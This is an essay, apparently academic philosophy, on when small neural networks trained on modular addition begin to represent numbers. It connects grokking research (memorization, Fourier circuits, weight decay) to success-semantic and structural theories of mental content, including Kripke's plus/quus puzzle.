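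*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer its training pairs without the circuit. A memorizing solution should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five of the 56 should have little effect on it.

The two measures divide training into three stages:

- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network is learning its training answers without the key frequencies.
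- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training loss and held-out loss both stay flat, so by the ordinary measures nothing is happening. But excluded loss rises, which means that the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies. Restricted loss starts to fall, and so does the sum of the squared weights.
- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off. The sum of the squared weights drops sharply as weight decay removes what remains of the memorizing solution. Held-out loss drops suddenly, and only now does held-out accuracy jump.

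For about 8,000 epochs, the network answers its training pairs correctly with a changing mixture of two mechanisms, with no single epoch at which it switches from one to the other. The boundaries between stages are bends in smooth curves. The epoch numbers come from one network, although Nanda and colleagues found similar stages in others. Both measures also rely on hindsight, so neither would have isolated a frequency that the network used briefly and then dropped.

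### Why the jump comes late

Even if the circuit is largely built by epoch 9,400, the network still fails on held-out pairs because it adds the scores from the circuit and the memorizing part. On a held-out pair, the memorizing part gives a high score to a wrong answer, and the circuit has to outweigh that score.

This is easy to calculate in a simulation by Varma and colleagues, which gives each mechanism a fixed table of scores and lets training adjust only its strength. Memorizing has strength m and the general circuit has strength g. On a training pair, both mechanisms add to the right answer's score, so it scores m + g and every other answer scores 0. On a held-out pair, the right answer scores g and one wrong answer scores m.

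The table below applies these rules to a network with 113 possible answers. The total strength stays at 10 to keep the comparison simple.

| m | g | Probability of right answer, training pairs | Probability of right answer, held-out pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99.5% | under 0.01% | 0.005 | 4.727 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.5% | 9.6% | 0.245 | 1.116 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.5% | 70.9% | 1.116 | 0.245 |
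| 0 | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 4.727 | 0.005 |

The training column never changes, although the source of the answers changes completely. Held-out accuracy counts only the highest-scoring answer, so it is 0 percent while m is greater than g and 100 percent once g is greater. In the second row, the correct held-out answer is already about ten times as probable as it would be under guessing, but accuracy is still 0 percent. A gradual shift from one mechanism to the other therefore produces a sudden jump in accuracy. In a real network, g overtakes m at different times for different pairs, so accuracy climbs over many epochs.

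### Traces in a memorizing network

Structure may be present even before circuit formation begins. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Anand Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on 30 percent of the sums modulo 97. He trained from 15 random starts and saved each network when its training accuracy first reached 99 percent.

In the finished networks, a typical unit's two input waves and its answer wave share a frequency, and the answer wave's starting angle is the sum of the other two. Swaroop tested whether the memorizing network already contained enough of this pattern to add with:

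1. For each hidden unit, he found the strongest frequency in its weights for the first number.
2. He read off the starting angles of the unit's three waves.
3. He built a new network from perfect waves with those frequencies and angles, using square waves for the inputs and cosines for the answers. All the waves had the same height, and he discarded everything else in the trained weights.

The memorizing networks got 0 percent of the held-out sums right, while the networks rebuilt from their weights averaged 85.2 percent. With cosines for the inputs as well, the average was 81.0 percent.

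Swaroop applied the same procedure to random weights to check whether networks rebuilt from perfect waves would add well whatever the waves' angles, in which case the experimenter would have supplied the addition. These networks scored about 1 percent, which is chance. The frequencies and angles from the trained weights therefore matter, and training must have created a usable relation among them.

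The procedure does help in another way, by giving every wave the same height. When Swaroop kept the heights and constants the network had learned, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Across different wave shapes and amounts of label noise, accuracy ranged from 37 to 63 percent. So part of the procedure's success comes from strengthening waves that have little influence in the network itself.

The contrast was even greater when 30 percent of the training labels had random errors. The networks' accuracy on held-out sums never jumped, and at the end of training they got 0.40 percent of the 6,586 sums right, which is fewer than guessing would get. Networks rebuilt from their final weights got 95.8 percent. So a network may have a usable pattern in its weights but never use it to answer new sums.

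At 99 percent training accuracy, the Fourier pattern is very faint. For three of the random starts, Swaroop scored how far each unit's strongest frequency stood out from the rest. Random weights score between 2 and 3, the memorizing networks averaged 2.57, and the finished networks averaged 14.4. Someone looking at one set of weights at a time could not have distinguished the memorizing networks from random ones.

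In 16 percent of the units, the strongest frequency was the same in the weights for both inputs and the output. If the three frequencies were independent, with 48 to choose from, this would happen in about 1 unit in 2,300.

The results also depend on how the hidden units respond to their inputs. Rebuilding worked well for two smooth versions of the cut-off at 0 and perfectly for units that square their input, but it gave only 1 percent accuracy for units with an S-shaped response, called tanh. Rebuilding also failed for tanh networks that had finished training, even though those networks got 99.6 percent of the held-out sums right. A failed reconstruction can therefore simply mean that the experimenter's template does not fit the network's version of the mechanism.

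### Present, used and sufficient

These experiments distinguish three things that "the network has the Fourier structure" could mean: that the structure is present in the weights, that the network's answers to training pairs depend on it, and that it is enough to give the right answers to new pairs.

In Swaroop's networks, the Fourier structure is present by the end of memorization. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the training answers gradually come to depend on the Fourier structure from about epoch 1,400, and the network starts answering new pairs correctly after epoch 9,400.

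Whether the structure is sufficient also depends on what else is in the network. If an experimenter isolates the waves in a memorizing network and makes them equally strong, they are enough to answer most new sums correctly. Without this intervention, they are too faint to overcome the memorizing solution, which dominates the output. A structural theorist who dates content by the structure's presence will therefore choose an earlier time than one who also requires the network to use it. The second theorist must then say how much use is enough.

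The two studies measured different things. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the output to find out whether the answers depended on them, and they write that the frequencies of the final network are "unused" during memorization. Swaroop looked for relations in the weights and concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. These conclusions can both be true, because a wave can be in the weights and have almost no effect on the answers.

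Swaroop did not delete the faint waves from the memorizing networks, so those waves may have contributed to the networks' answers on the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked only five frequencies, so they could have missed weak structure spread across the others. The networks also differ. Swaroop's finished networks use all 48 available frequencies, and he leaves open whether other architectures contain the same early structure.

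The two-layer networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* had more visible structure at this stage. They had 512 hidden units and were trained on 75 percent of the sums modulo 23. By the end of memorization, a single frequency had begun to dominate in many units, with noise at the others. The paper calls this a "perturbed Fourier solution". The pattern may have been clearer than in Swaroop's networks because the share of training data was larger. The networks still failed on every pair they had not seen in either order.

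### How the waves grow

We still have to explain how a network that is only memorizing could acquire the right relation between its waves. Wang and colleagues offer a possible answer by deriving the waves from the addition table rather than assuming them.

In the table, adding 1 to either input shifts the answer by one place. A wave keeps its shape under such a shift and changes only its starting angle. Wang and colleagues showed that, as a result, the frequencies in a hidden unit's weights grow almost independently when the weights are small.

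Take one frequency in one hidden unit. Let u, v and w be complex numbers that record the height and starting angle of its waves over the first number, the second number and the answers. The answer wave then changes at approximately this rate:

dw/dt ≈ C × u × v − λ × w

Here C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations govern u and v. Multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles, so training pushes the answer wave's angle towards the sum of the two input angles, which is the relation Swaroop extracted.

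The push exists even if the input weights are still random, because a random list of weights contains a little of every frequency. The output weights can therefore begin to line up with these random components while the input weights have hardly changed. This would reconcile Swaroop's result with the kernel account, in which a memorizing network keeps nearly the same features it started with.

Wang and colleagues did not draw this conclusion about memorizing networks, and their equation assumes small starting weights and smooth hidden units. But it fits Swaroop's results with different kinds of units. The constant C depends on how sharply a unit's response curves at 0. The reconstruction worked perfectly for squaring units, whose response curves at 0, and failed for tanh units, whose response does not.

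The same equations explain why a unit ends up with one main frequency. If the angles already agree and the three waves have the same height A, that height changes at the rate CA² − λA. The waves grow only if A is greater than λ/C, and otherwise weight decay shrinks them away.

A wave's growth speeds up as it gets larger. With C = 1 and no weight decay, two waves that start at heights of 1 and 0.8 reach 10 and 2.9 at time 0.9, and 100 and 3.8 at time 0.99. Real weights cannot keep growing like this, because the approximation fails once they are large, but a small initial lead can become decisive long before then.

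*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves a related result for squaring units and compares the competition to a lottery. The frequency that starts largest, with its angles closest to agreement, tends to win, so the random initialization largely determines which frequencies a network will use.

Wang and colleagues found that weight decay shrank most units almost to zero. The few that grew all had a strong dominant frequency.

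### Why the circuit replaces memory

The growth of the waves does not by itself explain why the memorizing solution is replaced, since that solution already answers every training pair correctly, leaving no errors to correct. Varma and colleagues explain the change by *efficiency*. One mechanism is more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with smaller weights overall.

Raising the right answer's score further continues to lower the loss, but it requires larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking. If the Fourier circuit can produce the same score with smaller weights than memorization needs, the network can reduce both its loss and its weights by relying more on the circuit and less on memorization.

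Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks that contained only one of the two mechanisms. They got pure memorizing by giving the training pairs random labels. They got a nearly pure Fourier circuit by using large training sets and checking that more than 95 percent of the size of the scores came from the circuit's waves. They compared how large the weights had to be to produce equally large scores. Memorizing needed larger weights as the number of training pairs rose, but the Fourier circuit did not.

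It follows that memorizing should be the more efficient mechanism for very small training sets, and the circuit for large ones. Near the crossover, neither should win clearly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs modulo 113, slightly above their estimate of the crossover. At least six ended with middling held-out accuracy, including one that settled at 83 percent. Others stayed at such a level for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels in turn, before they generalized fully. (They also predicted, correctly, that a finished network would lose its circuit if most of its training pairs were taken away.)

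A delay occurs only if the general circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn. In the simulation with two strengths, the delay disappeared when both mechanisms learned equally fast, and the general mechanism never grew when it was less efficient. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slower. Part of the reason may be that, in the growth equation, each wave's growth rate depends on the product of the other two waves' sizes, so it is tiny when all three are small.

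A simple example shows how the weights can change while the training answers stay right. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained a model with two weights to add ordinary numbers, using the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The model multiplies the first number by one weight and the second by the other, then adds the results. It quickly reached weights close to 0 and 2, which give the right answer for 1 + 1 but give 10 for 3 + 5.

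Every pair of weights that sums to 2 also gets the training example right. Among these, 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares. Weight decay moved the model slowly along the line from (0, 2) towards (1, 1), where it adds any two numbers correctly. Halfway along, at (0.5, 1.5), it would have answered 9 for 3 + 5, though its answer to 1 + 1 stayed almost exactly right throughout.

Musat proved a general version of this for very small weight decay and very small training steps. After memorizing, a network moves in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest without changing its answers on the training pairs. The loss only keeps the network close to the solutions that fit those pairs, while weight decay drives its movement among them.

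Musat also simulated addition modulo 37, recalculating the output weights at every step to keep the training loss at exactly zero. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. The vectors for the numbers formed circles during the run.

The proof assumes a squared-error loss, which can reach exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as the score for the right answer rises, so weight decay never acted alone on their network. The weights also need not shrink while the circuit takes over. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the weights kept growing while held-out loss fell sharply, and shrank only in a slow final stage. Weight decay was already removing unneeded frequencies while the weights grew.

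None of these accounts fully explains why Power and colleagues saw grokking in runs without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this leaves their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would also explain why the jump comes later when weight decay is small.

### Learning the rule without the delay

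With enough training pairs, networks learn the rule without the delay. Nanda and colleagues saw training loss and held-out loss fall together in this case. Varma and colleagues argue that more pairs make memorizing less efficient, which gives the circuit a larger advantage.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect with no extra data. Yildirim trained networks on the usual 30 percent of the sums modulo 113, but rescaled the vectors passing between layers to a fixed length and limited the size of the scores. Training and held-out accuracy rose together from the start, and the networks still used Fourier circuits.

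Yildirim's explanation is that the fixed length prevents the network from memorizing with large vectors, so it has to work with angles. This fits a formula that Truong and colleagues published in 2026, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the squared size of the memorizing weights to that of the later, general ones. If the two sizes are equal, the predicted delay is zero.

The fixed length helps only when it suits the task. Yildirim also tried it on a task in which a network must combine two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The order of the inputs matters in this task, and successful networks do not simply place the inputs on circles. Networks with the fixed length learned all their training pairs, but none generalized within the time allowed, whatever their random start.

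## What success theories say at each stage of training

Philosophers devised success theories for animals and people, who act to get what they want and sometimes fail. The adding network has no wants, so a success theory can apply to it only if something else sets the standard for success. The stage of training at which the network begins to represent numbers then depends heavily on what sets that standard.

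### Success semantics

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's contribution to the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar, which is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. He suggested that we might call a set of actions a belief that p when p is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful. As Nanay (2012) notes in *Success semantics*, Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs, and set aside those that people consciously assert in words or other symbols. Arithmetic is normally done in symbols, so applying the idea to sums already stretches it.

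In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. For Whyte, much as for Papineau, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. Someone who wants a cookie and believes the cookies are in the cupboard will go to the cupboard, and will get a cookie if the belief is true.

Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that true beliefs do not guarantee success. If the cupboard is locked and the person has no belief about the lock, the action fails even though none of the person's beliefs is false. Whyte replied that people also act on a belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this reply does not work. If we define the extra belief as whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, Whyte's principle becomes true by definition. If we define it as the belief people need before they will act, it need only represent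 the action as having a chance of success, so its truth does not guarantee success.

The agent's other beliefs also pose a problem, because an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. The standard reply, which resembles solving simultaneous equations, is to compare many actions that combine the same belief with different other beliefs, and to assign to that belief the condition shared by the successful actions.

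Two later versions drop the guarantee. Simon Blackburn takes cases where an action succeeds and asks what explains the success. He also asks this about the parts of a representation. According to the definition that González de Prado Salas (2018) quotes in *Still Unsuccessful*, a part refers to a thing if, when actions based on representations containing that part succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing.

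Nanay requires only that a state's correctness make success more likely, whatever else is in the agent's mind. This version covers states that directly guide bodily actions, such as the one that sets the direction and grip for picking up an apple. Applying it to a network's answers goes beyond what Nanay defends.

González de Prado Salas thinks that obstacles are still a problem for every version. The actions an agent would base on a belief may all depend on a condition that is not part of the belief's content. For example, cooking pasta and calibrating a thermometer both need boiling water and normal air pressure. If the agent does nothing else with the belief that the water is boiling, comparing these actions cannot show which condition belongs in the belief's content. The problem is worst for agents with few kinds of action, and the network has only one.

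### A checker in place of desire

To apply a success theory to the network, we can replace the fulfilment of a desire with passing a check. With p = 7 and the training pair (3, 5), this involves four steps:

1. **State.** The two tokens produce a pattern of activity in the hidden units.
2. **Answer.** The pattern causes the network to give one of the seven possible answers the highest probability.
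3. **Comparison.** The training loss measures how much probability the network gave to the label, which is 1.
4. **Correction.** Training changes the weights so that the label gets a higher score next time.

The state's content is then the condition under which the answer it causes passes the comparison.

With the logarithmic loss, the size of the correction has a simple form. For each possible answer c, the pressure on its score is

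(1 if c is the label, otherwise 0) − probability(c)

If the network gives the label a probability of 40 percent, the upward pressure on the label's score is 0.6, but at 99 percent it is only 0.01. A check that the network passes with high confidence therefore barely changes the network.

Whyte's account of desire comes close to this. To explain what fulfils a desire without assuming beliefs that already have content, he proposed that an outcome fulfils a basic desire if it makes the desire go away and also reinforces the behaviour that led to it. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* illustrates the need for reinforcement with a glass of sour milk, which may end hunger but does not encourage anyone to drink it again. Nothing in the network goes away when it answers correctly, but training does strengthen some answers at the expense of others. Training also differs from Whyte's reinforcement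 because the label raises the score of the right answer even when the network has given a wrong one, so training can move the network towards success before it has ever succeeded.

No philosopher seems to have defended this checker version for network arithmetic. The closest published view is in Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022), where a representation's content is whatever error-driven learning reliably tends to make it carry better information about. But for Buckner, content requires an agent that can detect its own errors. The adding network never receives its loss as an input. A separate training program computes the loss and adjusts the weights, so the network meets this requirement only if we count that program as part of the system.

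Brandom's locked cupboard poses little problem here, because nothing can intervene between the network's answer and its comparison with the label. An answer passes if and only if it matches. But then the truth of "The label for (3, 5) is 1" is enough to guarantee success, so perhaps the state is about a label rather than numbers. Since the labels are the correct sums in every check, we can't use the record of passes and failures to tell which of the two contents the state has.

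Blackburn suggests handling such cases by treating whatever all successes share as background, like the oxygen an animal needs for everything it does. The fact that the labels are correct sums would then be background, and the fact that 3 + 5 is 1 would explain why answering 1 succeeds. González de Prado Salas objects that what we count as background depends on what we want to explain. Someone looking for a bug in the labelling program, for example, would cite the labels. The objection seems right, so a success theorist who wants content about numbers needs a principled reason to prefer the arithmetical explanation.

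### When the answers acquire content

A state can have a success condition without succeeding, just as a false belief has content even though actions based on it fail. Suppose that before any training, the network gets the pair (3, 5) and answers 4. The answer would pass if the label were 4, so it has a success condition, and on the simplest form of the checker version it already has content. This makes content far too easy to have, since a die would represent sums if someone compared its throws with an answer key. The theory must also require that checking has shaped the state, and this requirement can be spelled out in more than one way.

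One option for a success theory is to require that the network has learned to pass the checks actually made. In Nanda and colleagues' run, it has done so by about epoch 1,400, which is the answer success theories were taken to give in the original puzzle.

On this version, if the network answers 62 for the held-out pair 40 and 90, it has not misrepresented anything, because training never corrected it on that pair. After the jump in test accuracy the network answers 17, but that answer has no content either, because training never checked it. This version therefore gives content to the circuit's answers for the 30 percent of the table used in training and none to the rest. A single mechanism produces all of these answers, so a theory of what the network represents should not divide them this way.

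*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that if we define content by success, we cannot use content to explain success. The paper defends success-linked theories in general against this argument. The argument still has some force against this version, because saying "the network passed because it represented the sum correctly" comes close to repeating that it passed.

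A success theory could instead require the network to be right on all pairs. The network would then begin to represent numbers when held-out accuracy jumps. This treats training and held-out pairs alike, but it rules out error, since a network that got one sum wrong would not represent sums at all. Requiring success on *most* pairs allows for error but makes the threshold arbitrary. One of the networks trained by Varma and colleagues settled at 83 percent held-out accuracy, and the theory does not seem to provide a way to decide whether that is enough.

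An approach like Nanay's puts the start of representation between these two dates. Midway through circuit formation, the circuit may encode the right sum for 40 and 90 while the memorizing solution still gives 62 a higher score. This is the familiar problem of other beliefs, in which one state is correct but another part of the system misdirects the behaviour. Under the rules of Varma and colleagues' simulation, adding a circuit of strength 4 to a memorizing solution of strength 6 raises the probability of the right held-out answer from about 0.2 percent to 9.6 percent. The circuit's state therefore makes success much more likely, and would do so however strong the memorizing solution was.

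On this view, content would begin during circuit formation, possibly thousands of epochs before the jump. But this result depends on treating the network's answer as a set of probabilities. If the answer is the most probable number, the network answers 62 with or without the circuit, and its chance of success is zero either way.

### Task functions

Shea's theory needs neither desires nor a verdict on each separate answer. It starts from what he calls a *task function*, an outcome that meets two conditions:

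- **The outcome is robust.** The system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of relevant external conditions.
- **The outcome has the right history.** Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has stabilized it. Alternatively, someone designed the system to produce it.

A squirrel that raids a bird feeder meets the first condition because it gets the nuts from many starting points, despite wind and the occasional fall. A ball that constantly shakes itself may also reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but Shea does not count this because the ball does the same thing whatever its circumstances.

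The network's training fits the history condition quite well. Shea allows for learning in which the bad consequences of other behaviours stabilize the right one, which covers a network whose weights change most when its answers are wrong.

Robustness is harder to apply because Shea sets no minimum for how many different inputs a system must handle, and so doesn't settle how many sums the network must get right. He says that robustness comes in degrees. He counts two inputs as different only if the system is sensitive to the difference and its response to one is not a mere generalization from how it deals with the other. For example, a device that responds to temperatures of both 20°C and 19.5°C has one type of input, but if it also responds to an increase in light, it has two.

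The memorizing network does surprisingly well by this test. It distinguishes thousands of training pairs, and it did not get any of them right by generalizing from the others. The finished circuit uses a single formula for every pair, but it still gives (3, 5) and (3, 6) different angles and different answers. The device in the temperature analogy, by contrast, treats 19.5°C and 20°C as the same. The analogy therefore does not really support the perverse conclusion that the circuit handles fewer types of input than the memorizing network.

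By this definition, then, a network can have a task function before it succeeds on the held-out pairs. Shea's account most naturally suggests that giving correct sums becomes a weakly robust outcome during memorization and a much more robust one after the jump. He holds that representational explanations generally become more valuable as robustness increases. On this reading, the jump strengthens an explanation that was already available, and there is no single point in training at which success begins to support content.

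A strict reader could object that the network has no task function at any stage, because almost no external conditions, such as wind or obstacles, affect it. With fixed weights, the same pair always leads to the same answer. One could reply that the pair is the network's whole environment, so a wide range of pairs provides all the variation there is. But Shea lists inputs and external conditions separately, and his examples of robustness involve much more variation than this.

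It is also unclear whether the outcome that training has stabilized is "giving the correct sum" or "giving the trained answer to a trained pair", since both describe the network's successes equally well at the memorizing stage. Answering 62 to 40 and 90 is a malfunction if the outcome is giving the correct sum, but it falls outside the function altogether if the outcome is only giving trained answers.

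Shea says that a system usually produces an outcome robustly in roughly the same contexts in which the outcome became stable. In the finished network the two sets of contexts differ, because it succeeds on the whole table although training stabilized only its answers to the training pairs. The clause about design could settle which set matters, since the experimenters built the network to add. But Shea sets design aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

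For a system to represent something, Shea requires not only a task function but also internal states whose relations to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence, explain how the system achieves the outcome. Memorization may not provide those states, even if it provides the task function.

### Sums are true in every situation

"3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7" is true in every possible situation, which creates a problem for our assumption so far that it can serve as a success condition. As González de Prado Salas notes, the defenders of success semantics he discusses all assume that we can characterize a belief's content by the set of possible situations in which it is true. On their assumption, all true sums have the same content, so the state that leads the network to answer 17 to 40 and 90 would represent the same thing as the state that leads it to answer 18 to 40 and 91. Requiring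 that the condition make success more likely does not help, because a condition that holds in every situation cannot raise the probability of anything.

Part of the problem disappears if we treat each pair the network could receive as a different situation. Whatever state causes the network to answer 17 then leads to success if the current pair sums to 17 modulo 113, which is true of 113 pairs and false of the other 12,656. This condition makes a difference to success, because answering 17 succeeds once in 113 times on a randomly chosen pair, but always succeeds when the pair meets the condition.

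But a state can have this content only if it recurs. In the finished network, the angles for 17 recur. In the memorizing network, the activity patterns for the training pairs whose answer is 17 share only the fact that the output weights turn them into that answer. We could define a state as "any activity that produces the answer 17", but such a state is hardly distinct from the behaviour it is supposed to cause.

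This approach also cannot distinguish representing that 40 and 90 make 17 from representing that 41 and 89 do. The two claims are true in the same situations but are about different numbers, so distinguishing them requires content that has parts. If the vectors for 40 and 90 stand for those numbers, then the network's response to the pair can inherit a content that involves them. This seems to be the best reply available to a success theorist, but the theory must first explain how the number vectors come to stand for anything.

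### Plus and quus

Passing the checks also does not determine which function the network's answers are about. A function can agree with addition on every training pair and still give any of 113 answers for each of the 8,939 held-out pairs, so 113 to the power 8,939 functions fit the training data. Only one of them is addition, and the memorizing network computes one of the others.

Saul Kripke raised this problem for people who add in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5 to be faithful to what she meant before. All her earlier answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about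 her makes it true that she meant plus.

One answer is that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite, but addition covers numbers too large for anyone to think about. He also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes. If her dispositions determine which function she means, then any mistake she is disposed to make is instead a correct answer for some other function.

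Kripke's point about infinity does not apply to the network, because its domain is finite. An experimenter can test all 12,769 pairs, and once held-out accuracy reaches 100 percent, the network's dispositions match addition over the whole table.

His point about mistakes still applies. The memorizing network is disposed to answer 62 when given 40 and 90. If a network's dispositions determine which function it computes, this network has correctly computed a function whose value for that pair is 62, rather than made a mistake about addition. The same reasoning applies to a fully trained network that gives a single wrong answer, so on this account no network ever gets a sum wrong.

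The checker version is easier to defend, because its standard lies outside the network. The program that produced the labels adds the two numbers and takes the remainder, so it would have given 40 and 90 the label 17 if that pair had been in the training set. If the checks that *would* have been made also count, addition is the standard from the beginning, and 62 is an error even during memorization.

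This reply also has a problem. Two runs could have the same random start, settings and training labels, but in one of them the experimenters' program would assign the label 5 to every held-out pair. The two networks would have identical weights at every epoch, yet on this reply their answers would differ in content because of labels that never affected either network. Many philosophers accept that content depends on a system's surroundings, but they usually mean surroundings that the system or its ancestors have had some contact with.

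Buckner's theory suggests that the memorizing network's states may already be about sums if training reliably leads to states that track the sum of any pair. However, he requires learning to improve the representation *in response to error*, and much of the circuit's growth depends on weight decay, which does not respond to errors. If an experimenter switched off weight decay at epoch 1,400, the network would probably never generalize. Two networks with identical weights at that moment would then differ in content because one had weight decay switched off.

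Ramsey's later work lets us compare the two stages without finding one fact that selects addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains that he came to regard general beliefs as rules for judging, of the form "if I meet one of these, I shall regard it as one of those". He evaluated mental habits by how often they lead to truth. By that measure, the memorizing habit leads to truth for about 30 percent of the table and the finished habit for nearly all of it. But this does not answer Kripke, because we get the 30 percent figure only by assuming that the sums are the right answers.

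### Answers and the numbers in them

In Ramsey's example, the chicken's avoidance counts as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. The chicken's state doesn't need one part that stands for caterpillars and another that stands for poison. Similarly, a network's answer to (3, 5) could be true or false as a whole before anything in the network stands for 3. Even an entry in a literal lookup table might have a truth condition of this kind.

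The puzzle's third step, that number content begins with memorization if success fixes content, conflates the content of whole answers with the content of the vectors for individual numbers. Success during the memorizing stage may give content to whole answers, but that does not settle whether the vector for 3 is about the number 3.

Fred Dretske's theory shows how success-based learning might give content to the vectors. As Buckner describes it, learning recruits an internal state to control behaviour because the state indicates something in the environment, and the state comes to represent what it indicates. The vector for 40 perfectly indicates that the token for 40 is present, and training then gives the vector a role in producing answers. But this makes the vector at most a representation of the *token*. Since the token and the number are perfectly correlated in the experiment, correlation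 alone cannot make the vector about the number.

Blackburn's definition is more promising. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, nearly 68 training answers depend on the vector for 40. If those answers succeed partly because of something about 40, then the vector refers to 40, even though the network fails on most of the other pairs that contain 40. Blackburn prefers to start with the parts of sentences because people seldom or never use some sentences, and held-out pairs are much like those unused sentences. If the vectors for 40 and 90 refer to numbers because of the training pairs, then the answer 62 has the content that 40 + 90 is 62, and the network has misrepresented the sum.

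The training labels also greatly narrow down which numbers the tokens could stand for, provided that we read the answers as sums. The sums stay true if we multiply every number by the same nonzero amount. With p = 7, for example, doubling turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2. With p = 113, there are 112 such readings, including the ordinary one. With 3,830 randomly chosen training pairs, it is practically certain that the only other reading that makes all the training sums true is the one in which every token stands for 0. This assumes that each number has the same reading as an input and as an answer.

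Later success cannot narrow down the readings further, because all 112 also make every held-out sum true. Only 0 has a role that singles it out, since adding it changes nothing. If the tokens stand for numbers because of their role in successful sums, they must do so as positions in a system, and that system has the same structure under each reading.

But the labels have this property whether or not the network uses it. A literal lookup table of the same training pairs would fit the same 112 readings. Under Blackburn's definition, something about 40 must explain the successes, and for the memorizing network that explanation is weak. The arithmetic of 40 explains why the experimenters' program produced those labels, but not how the network came to match them, since networks can memorize random labels in much the same way.

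The finished network, by contrast, answers 17 to 40 and 90 although its training data did not include the answer for that pair. We can explain its success only by describing how the states for 40 and 90 combine and why that combination agrees with addition. A success theorist who uses Blackburn's definition in this demanding way therefore has good reason to say that the number states acquire their content when the circuit forms, but a structural theorist would give the same reason.

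## What structural theories say at each stage of training

A success theorist and a structural theorist can both cite the Fourier circuit to explain why the vector for 40 is about 40. For the structural theorist, the circuit matters because relations among its states mirror relations among numbers. When this mirroring begins depends on which relations count and whether the network must use them.

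### Mirroring made precise

Shea defines mirroring, which he calls structural correspondence, for a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among the things they might represent. On a map, V could be "within 5 cm of" and H could be "within 5 km of". There is a correspondence if some function f assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and meets this condition for all vehicles u and v:

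V(u, v) if and only if H(f(u), f(v))

Addition relates three numbers at a time, so the condition becomes:

V(u, v, w) if and only if f(u) + f(v) = f(w) modulo p

With p = 7 and a single circle, suppose V holds when the angles of u and v add up to the angle of w, ignoring full turns. If f assigns each point its usual number, the condition holds for all 343 ordered triples of points.

The function f may assign the same number to several vehicles, which is necessary for the hidden layer because 49 pairs of inputs lead to only seven sums. But f must assign each number to at least one vehicle. Otherwise we could assign 0 to every vehicle, let V hold among all of them, and get a perfect correspondence with the fact that 0 + 0 = 0.

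### Simulating addition

In *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Robert Cummins applied the idea of mirroring to how a machine turns inputs into outputs, using an adding machine as his example. Pressing its keys and lighting up its display are physical events, and they count as addition because we can interpret the keys and display as numbers so that the display always shows the sum. On Cummins's account, the machine's states represent numbers because, under that interpretation, the machine simulates addition. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, lists this among the structural theories that don't appeal to purpose.

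This version does exclude some networks. Suppose the memorizing network has learned from a training pair to answer 62 to 40 and 22. If it also answers 62 to the held-out pair 40 and 90, the same answer occurs twice in the row for 40. No answer occurs twice in a row of an addition table, so we cannot turn the network's answers into addition by giving each token and each answer a different number.

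On Cummins's account, number content begins with the jump in held-out accuracy if simulating addition requires getting the whole table right, or at the end of memorization if the training pairs are enough. Success theorists have the same two options because his account, like theirs, depends only on inputs and outputs. A structural theorist who wants the start of number content to depend on the circuit itself has to look inside the network.

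### Why resemblance is cheap

The simplest structural theory requires only that the network's internal states stand in some relation that mirrors addition. We can always define such a relation, even for the memorizing network's random vectors. Shea gives a general recipe for doing so. We assign numbers to the vehicles (here, the vectors) in any way we like, then define a relation that holds among the vehicles whenever the addition relation holds among their assigned numbers. There are 5,040 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 6 to seven vectors, and for each of them some relation among the vectors mirrors addition perfectly. On this version of the theory, the network represents numbers before its first training step, and so does any other set of seven distinct objects.

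The mathematician Max Newman made the point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if any relation counts, saying that a collection has a certain structure tells us only that it has enough members. Shea illustrates this with the British survey of India. The pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded to India's towns and rivers under some mapping, but producing a usable map still took enormous effort.

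By 1996, the structural theorist Cummins accepted that resemblance does not fix a unique content. According to Coelho Mollo, Cummins tried to save the explanatory value of representation by adding a separate theory, based on purposes, of what a representation is *aimed at*. Other structural theorists restrict which relations count. They might require, for instance, that an experimenter can find the relation in the network by a simple, standard method.

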